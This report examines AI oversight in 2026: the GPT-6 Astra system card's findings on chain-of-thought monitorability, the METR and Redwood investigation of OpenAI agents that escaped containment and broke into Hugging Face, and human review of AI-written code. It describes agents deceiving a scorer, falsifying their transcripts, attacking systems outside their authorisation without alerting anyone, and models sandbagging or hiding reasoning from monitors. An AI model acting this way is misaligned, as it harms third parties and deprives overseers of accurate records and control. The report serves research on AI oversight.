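OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions about the reasoning text that the model followed, in OpenAI's test (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about the reasoning text that the model followed, in UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
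| Time horizon on maths problems without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the reasoning text, after OpenAI told the model to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Simulated coding tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested | 2.8% | 9.6% |

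Even when nobody encouraged the models to hide anything, Astra's chain of thought scored lower than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. Its chain of thought was more often empty or nearly empty, and what it did write often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but persisted in others. In one set of health questions, adding the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to that opinion.

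Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in one test of secret side tasks, Astra scored better only because it was worse at concealing what it had done. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse with Astra.

The increase in control was much larger. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, followed instructions about its reasoning text only 1.7% of the time at the length shown in the table. In one example, the models were told to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning on a physics problem. GPT-5.5 failed to do so after spending much of its chain of thought discussing whether to obey. Astra complied from the first word and still got the answer right. UK AISI found that Astra's control weakened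 considerably over longer reasoning.

Astra can also do far more without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI's figure of 30.9 minutes means Astra solved about half of the competition problems of that length with no chain of thought. The figure may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Skill at maths also doesn't show that a model could plan a harmful act silently. But if the figure is roughly right, Astra can skip written reasoning on many tasks where Sol depended on it.

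### When the model has instructions to hide something

OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave and avoid detection. The monitors' success depended mainly on whether the misbehaviour was visible in the model's actions. In a sabotage test, Astra was much better than Sol at avoiding a monitor that read only its reasoning, but it almost never got past a specialised monitor that also saw its actions. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a computer that the task did not authorise it to touch. A monitor that saw everything caught every successful attack.

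Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) was much harder to catch. On a multiple-choice test about dangerous knowledge, instructions to do badly lowered the accuracy of both models from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, its chain of thought revealed the sandbagging less than 11% of the time on this test and never on a software test. Seeing the model's actions did not solve the problem, because a deliberate mistake looks much like an honest one. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This matters because developers use such tests to decide whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

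In most of these experiments, Astra was following instructions to hide something. But in the test with the unauthorised target, the monitor went from catching 100% of attacks to catching substantially fewer when Astra was told that a monitor would read its reasoning. This shows that the model can become harder to monitor without being told to avoid the monitor, which OpenAI had not seen with Sol. It doesn't show that Astra would attack anything on its own, because OpenAI had instructed it to carry out the attack.

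A model might learn to hide other reasoning in innocent-looking text, and a monitor could then read every word and miss it. OpenAI tested for this by giving Astra maths problems to solve secretly while it did programming work, choosing problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but the most reassuring finding is that a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed.

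OpenAI infers that undetected misbehaviour is probably confined to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. The evidence for this is good in maths, but the monitor in this test was set up to look for irrelevant maths, and long calculations are hard to disguise. Other kinds of misbehaviour might need written reasoning only for their innocent parts, like the thief's shift rota. The UK AISI result also suggests that the range of tasks a model can do without written reasoning is growing quickly.

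### Fewer flags from a less reliable monitor

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model was better aligned than Sol. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, had both models continue from the same point in simulation, and used a monitor to check the results. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, compared with 73 for Sol. Minor flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

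These results depend on the same kind of monitoring that became less reliable, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Most of it is probably real, though. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor would have had to miss more than half of the serious cases it would have caught with Sol. That is unlikely, because the monitor could see the models' actions, and actions such as deleting files are hard to overlook.

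Astra's awareness of tests is a separate problem, and it appeared in the model's reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated tasks. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But OpenAI could exclude only the tasks in which a model wrote down its awareness, and Astra writes less than Sol.

Apollo Research, the outside group that had also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra showed signs of test awareness in 41.1% of its runs, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

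UK AISI found a weakness that OpenAI's averages do not show. In simulated cybersecurity exercises whose rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules prohibited using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. In a subset of runs, UK AISI found that Astra's chain of thought always included reasoning about what the exercise allowed, but the model often went ahead anyway. The chain of thought therefore still showed investigators that the model had not simply overlooked the limits, which they could not have learned from its actions alone.

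### Strange words and missing summaries

Chains of thought can also become harder to monitor because people can't tell what the words mean. UK AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's and more often unclear. AISI expected context to explain some of the unclear phrases, but not all. Early evidence suggested that Astra's reasoning might become less legible later in a long task.

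Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("People find it harder and harder to understand AI"), summarises a podcast interview in which Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, whose job is reading models' chains of thought, described several words that become far more frequent during training than in normal English, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade". Schoen estimated that the words have roughly their ordinary meaning about a third of the time and are too vague to pin down in the rest. A model might write "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a maths problem and then continue with the problem.

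"Craft" is easier to interpret, because models seem to use it to mean turning private reasoning into a message for the user. According to Schoen, the strange vocabulary arises because nothing in training requires the reasoning to be standard English, so models develop shorthand, as people do in notes to themselves. People can usually explain their shorthand, but when users ask a model why it kept writing "illusions", it denies having used the word.

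Schoen also described an experiment in which researchers told a model that whoever scored its work preferred one action and OpenAI preferred another, then swapped the preferences. The model's choices followed the scorer's preference and barely responded to OpenAI's. Early in training, models wrote a great deal about what the scorer wanted. Later they stopped writing about it but followed the scorer's preferences even more closely. If the podcast summary is accurate, the experiment illustrates why a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of good intentions.

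Most outsiders never see the raw reasoning text. Pachocki says that OpenAI has hidden it since its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable, but also to stop competitors from training on it. Users get summaries instead, though in some of UK AISI's long cybersecurity runs, up to 80% of the steps had no summary. According to Techno 之王, a comparison of several companies' summaries with the raw text found that the summaries made models sound more cheerful, in one case turning a complaint about a tedious task into enthusiasm for a challenge. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

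### Recurrent depth and the other suspected causes

If Astra became harder to monitor only because it is more capable, the problem will probably get worse with every new model. If OpenAI's design or training choices were responsible, the company could reverse them.

The most controversial suspect is recurrent depth. A model with this design sends its activations through some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If h stands for the activations and F for the repeated layers, the model computes

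h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), …, hᵣ = F(hᵣ₋₁)

and passes hᵣ on to the remaining layers. Suppose a model has 100 layers and goes through 40 of them three times. It can then take 60 + 3 × 40 = 180 steps in a row before it has to write anything, up from 100, without needing any more weights. This is an efficient way to make a model more capable, but it weakens the reason why transformers have to write out their reasoning.

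Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used this technique and that several safety experts were alarmed. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer see a model's reasoning at all. They were less concerned that it had made Astra itself much harder to monitor. OpenAI says that Astra uses the technique only lightly and that the effect on monitorability was small.

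In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's increased control over its chain of thought, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. It found that this control rose along with the model's ability to work without written reasoning, and that it rose especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Critics point out that monitorability declined much more steeply than earlier models suggested it would, and doubt that greater capability explains all of the decline.

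Training pressure is hard to rule out. OpenAI has admitted that it accidentally scored chains of thought while training several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, though not GPT-5.5. In an analysis that Redwood Research reviewed, OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are hard to measure. Pressure can also be indirect, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give acceptable answers may also affect how it reasons. Pachocki adds that models now reason while they use tools and communicate with people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to separate the reasoning it leaves alone from the behaviour it trains.

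On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Pachocki. The researchers examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. They measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model works without a chain of thought and how well it can control one.

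Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at working silently. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reducing this uncertainty is the purpose of pretraining, so a developer can't avoid this part of the problem without making a worse model. Some changes in architecture also improved silent work. Reinforcement learning and text written by other models could increase control. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

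The study partly supports both sides. Greater capability seems to reduce monitorability, as OpenAI said in September, but architecture also matters, at least for silent work. The system card's statement that architecture was not responsible referred only to control. Neither finding shows how much capability and architecture each contributed to Astra's decline.

The two indirect measures also have limits. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors. The ability to rewrite a chain of thought is therefore not evidence that a model intends to deceive anyone. Инк also attributes the decline partly to the wish to save computing power. Every token costs money, so a company that serves millions of users has reason to prefer models that write less.

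### Pachocki and his critics

Pachocki hopes that researchers will learn which kinds of training preserve monitorability, and he wants to combine reading chains of thought with monitors that examine activations directly. But he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He calls for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

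He also argues for continuing because the world will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI. This is a serious argument, since attackers will eventually have capable models whatever OpenAI does. But it is less persuasive for models that their developers can't monitor well, because defenders need to know they can trust their own AI.

During the dispute over recurrent depth, Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as TNW (2026) reports. He was concerned that competitors might give up on readable reasoning if they wrongly believed that OpenAI had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. According to Fortune, he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

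Both men had signed the July 2025 paper, and OpenAI did much of what it recommended. The company built tests and published unflattering results in detail. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed the third recommendation, to use the results in decisions about training and release. OpenAI weighed Astra's lower monitorability against its better alignment. The paper explicitly allowed that trade-off, but it described a small loss in monitorability and a dramatic gain in alignment. OpenAI had tightened its internal controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it then extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools.

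OpenAI promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model was aligned. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell when a model reaches it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The later model also showed more signs of recognising tests and more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

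### Paying for readable reasoning

One way to preserve monitorability is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. In its December 2025 work, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation spanned a hundredfold range, gave them the same reinforcement learning problems, and compared their monitorability at equal levels of ability. A small model that wrote a lot could often match a large one that wrote little, and it was easier to monitor. A large model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

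The drawback is cost. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters needs 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show the trade-off:

large model: 2 × 500 billion × 1,000 = 1 quadrillion operations

small model: 2 × 100 billion × 10,000 = 2 quadrillion operations

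The small model costs twice as much to run and produces ten times as much text for a monitor to read. It may also take longer, because it writes its tokens one after another. OpenAI calls the sacrifice a "monitorability tax". At equal running cost, the tax is slightly lower ability.

The evidence for this trade-off is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once and measured ability only in maths, science and programming, and one model did not fit the pattern. The method can't help when no smaller model can do the task. The results for Astra also suggest that longer chains of thought aren't always enough, since some still omitted what had influenced its answers.

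OpenAI thought in 2025 that developers might eventually have to accept this tax to deploy models safely. A company that did so alone would have a slower or more expensive product than its competitors, which is one reason for the industry-wide standard Kokotajlo proposed.

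## The Hugging Face break-in: what investigators could learn about a closed model

Less than two months before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had to work out why hundreds of its agents had attacked another company. Most of the evidence was text the agents had written.

The attack grew out of a July 2026 test in which OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, on agents it meant to keep offline and apart from one another. The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

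About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers could not send the research model questions, so it was more closed than most closed models. OpenAI invited the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR published the findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day OpenAI published a technical report.

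### Six days on site

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, originally agreed to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. By the end they had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers and had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought. They also had a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

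On their first two visits, the investigators had only up to 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could identify the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

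For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts. The investigators could now trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had sent them, and six more to a likely author. They then discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, one of the main findings, which they would have missed if they had stopped after the second visit.

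METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill for all of this, and gained standing access only later. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry could cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives these as 7 to 13 July, while METR says the period formally began on 26 June but almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. The investigators paraphrased other passages.

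METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report notes. It also admits that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes. OpenAI shared data generously in this case, but it had no obligation to do so.

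### A model nobody could question

The investigators never had access to the research model itself. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI had locked down the weights by 23 July and stopped all use of the model on 25 July, four days before the investigators arrived.

That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out the most informative experiments. Even black-box access would have let the investigators put new copies of the model in a simulation of the same situation and change one thing at a time. They could have checked whether the agents would still attack if their tasks were solvable, or if no other agent had attacked first. Instead they had to infer causes from a record of what had happened.

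After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. The company does not say which model it tested, so the result may not apply to the one that led the attack.

Neither report describes any study of the models' internal activations. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a post on his personal blog, Henry (2026) searched both reports for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none. OpenAI may have done such work without publishing it, but there is no public record of anyone looking for the mechanism behind the most serious known misbehaviour by a group of AI agents.

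### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, the whole set contained 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than thirty years to finish.

The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages about the transcripts. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable" and says it had to defer to them substantially because their work was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

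Such mistakes become visible once someone checks the data. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, which was harder to correct for. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

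The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol as an assistant, although it had also taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying about the transcripts, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another company would have been less likely to share the attackers' outlook, but OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts.

Even simple counts depended on how the investigators phrased their instructions. When they asked how many agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, the answer was at least 20%, whereas earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

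The count of successful tampering is more reliable. The search found clear evidence of it in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about. The agents in these transcripts had learned to make a transcript show a false result for a command, or to run a different command from the one shown. In one test, an agent appeared to tell the computer to print "REAL", but the transcript shows the reply "SPOOFTEST".

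All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments like this one. METR could not rule out better-hidden ones, but reasoned that if agents had made any, some intermediate cases should also have turned up. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that agents altered the transcripts it reviewed. The two organisations may have meant different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

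### Why the agents attacked

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, but the transcripts suggest a stranger explanation. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Many of the agents on the message board had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.

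The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they did not simply submit the flags. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, and hoped Hugging Face's private data would reveal how it worked. But OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to METR, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

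This would be very hard to work out from the agents' actions alone. An observer would have seen agents that already had the answers break into a company that might store them. The chains of thought supply the missing piece, which is what the agents believed about the scorer. They are the best evidence in the case that a model's written reasoning can help people understand it.

METR says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer. To test this, an AI agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack in the hour when new arrivals peaked, and noted every reason they gave.

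| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agent had to choose one main motive for each attacker, it labelled about 60% as seeking the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or earlier records. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might want a record of an earlier attempt to get the answer or to see how the scorer had treated it.

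OpenAI still describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions. If that is right, a developer can guard against similar attacks by keeping the answers out of reach. That won't be enough if the agents were trying to deceive whatever checks their work, because they would have a reason to attack the checking system even when there are no answers to steal.

The evidence is stronger that the agents knew nobody had authorised what they were doing. One wrote that the user had given permission to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

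The investigators could not examine how training had produced this behaviour, because that question was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, including into whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

For now, the only account of the training comes from OpenAI, which used AI to review millions of past runs. It found that some agents had earned rewards by cheating, and that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This supports the view that impossible tasks led agents to use the board,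 without relying on the reasons the agents gave. But outsiders have been unable to check OpenAI's findings about training.

### Whether monitoring would have stopped the attack

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" if it had been running in July. At the time, the company monitored reasoning mainly when its staff used agents for coding, and less in research tests like this one. The incident showed that containment failed, but it didn't test the current monitoring system, which wasn't running. According to Henry, the physicist Barak Shoshany has nonetheless cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring are "disproven".

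OpenAI's claim is plausible. The first message on the agents' new board appeared about 60 hours before Hugging Face's servers first returned internal data, so the monitor would have had about 36 hours to notice something and still give a day's warning. Within six hours of the first message on the main board, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. Many wrote openly about cheating, so a monitor could have missed most of the messages and still raised the alarm.

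However, OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident and adjusting its searches to find this kind of behaviour. OpenAI does not say how often the monitor raises false alarms, and staff who receive too many may stop taking them seriously. METR did not test the claim because safeguards were outside its scope.

OpenAI staff had also seen warnings without the new monitor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking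 tests two days later.

So the failure was partly one of practice, but turning on the monitor would not have been enough unless someone also treated its alarms as a reason to stop. OpenAI's new rules require staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

### What the agents' own words can prove

The agents' reasoning could have been enough to prevent the attack but not to settle why it happened. A single revealing sentence is enough to raise an alarm, but investigators can't rely on the text to explain motive unless it is honest and reasonably complete.

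Investigators can check much of what the agents did against other records, but they cannot check the agents' true motives this way. The stolen credentials that OpenAI found, for example, included two that Hugging Face had already replaced during its own investigation. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from clocks that the agents happened to read. OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

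Investigators have some reason to trust the agents' reasoning more than the record of their actions. The agents worked hard to falsify that record but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it. METR searched for agents planning to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none. But future models may learn from accounts of this incident that investigators do read chains of thought, and Astra has already shown much more control over what it writes.

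Activations would provide evidence that depends less on the agents' honesty. But Henry, who builds probes, says his do not show what a model intends, and he cites Google DeepMind's view that most interpretability methods struggle with long, complicated tasks like these. Activations could still help test particular claims, such as whether the agents were thinking about human reviewers when they wrote only about the scorer.

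Researchers may still be able to try this. OpenAI kept the model's weights in restricted storage, so researchers with access could rerun the transcripts through the model and recover most of its activations at the time. The falsified passages would also be usable, because the agents received the same false output that appears in the transcripts.

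## AI systems that write their developers' code and research

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had AI agents do much of the reading because people could not get through the transcripts. AI developers increasingly have the same problem in their ordinary work, since their models now write most of their code and a growing share of their research. A company can own a model's weights, training data and records and still lose track of how it is making its next model.

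### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its production systems in May. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its method of tracing who wrote each line misses some of Claude's work, and because some of the other lines come from older automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders had put the share at 90% or more, but that figure included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had questioned an earlier version of that claim.

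An engineer can understand code that she didn't write, so the share of code written by AI matters less than the total volume. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure is based on the number of lines and not their quality. But anyone reviewing all of that code would still have eight times as many lines to read, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

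Anthropic also uses Claude to review code. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs before the company merges it. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer is a real improvement, but it does not show people how the code works.

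Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to a measure the company published in September (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", which Anthropic defines as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), who quote this definition in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that it does not require the person to understand what they approve.

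Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built this measure from internal records, including Slack messages. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they don't have those records. The June report put Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at 76%, but Claude also judged which sessions succeeded. It counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session with a mistake that neither the user nor Claude noticed would therefore count as a success, and such mistakes become more likely as users understand less of the work.

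People still seem to be better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. Its best model in April 2026 beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, again with Claude as judge. But in a repeat of the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

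Raj reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any given time in August on its most-used internal platform, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took place. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the billion or more decisions that Anthropic analysed. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. This may be a sensible way to catch misbehaviour, but a person who sees 50 alarming transcripts a week learns very little about the research the other agents are doing.

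### What happened to review at one company

Anthropic has not published figures on how closely its staff read Claude's code. The best evidence on what happens to human review comes from another firm. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Their data, from January 2024 to April 2026, covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can inspect before the company merges them.

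The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then, it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as the work of AI. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
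| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with a written human comment would have risen from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were not doing less. But the number with no human review would have risen ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

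Reviewers checked AI-written code at least as carefully as their colleagues' code. When He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowed for their size, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Human review still declined, because there was too much to read. Towards the end of the study, the company also began to let some changes through with only an AI review.

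The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough check for AI developers: tracing serious defects back to see how much human and automated review each had received. He and colleagues also studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so they regard the rise in output as closer to an upper bound than an average.

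Open-source projects, whose code and reviews are public, show a similar strain. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for code with detectable AI use and 46% for other code. Reviewers writing the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code would produce about this drop. Accounts that submitted hundreds of pull requests per quarter got a human review on fewer than 30% of them, compared with about 80% for other people who showed no sign of using AI.

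Findings on how people review AI-generated code are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers may be looking at a smaller share of changes but working harder on the ones they review.

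### Certifying a proof that nobody has followed

In mathematics, a machine can sometimes guarantee that work is correct, in which case it matters little if people read less of it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. A mathematician who spent a week on each would need about fourteen years to read them. But many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs can be checked automatically by a program.

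A proof checker has a fixed list of rules and accepts a proof only if every step applies one of them correctly. Suppose that S(n) means the number after n, so that 2 is S(S(0)). Addition then needs two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, one writes

2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

The first two steps use the second rule, the third uses the first rule, and the last follows from the definition of 4. At each step, the checker only compares symbols with the pattern in a rule, even in a proof with ten million steps. People can therefore rely on a theorem whose proof nobody has read, if they trust the checker, which is small enough for experts to inspect.

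A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the one they had in mind. For example, Lean's standard mathematical library defines division by zero to give zero, so 1/0 = 0 is a theorem there. This convention is convenient and harmless to people who know about it, but a reader who doesn't could misread a certified statement about fractions.

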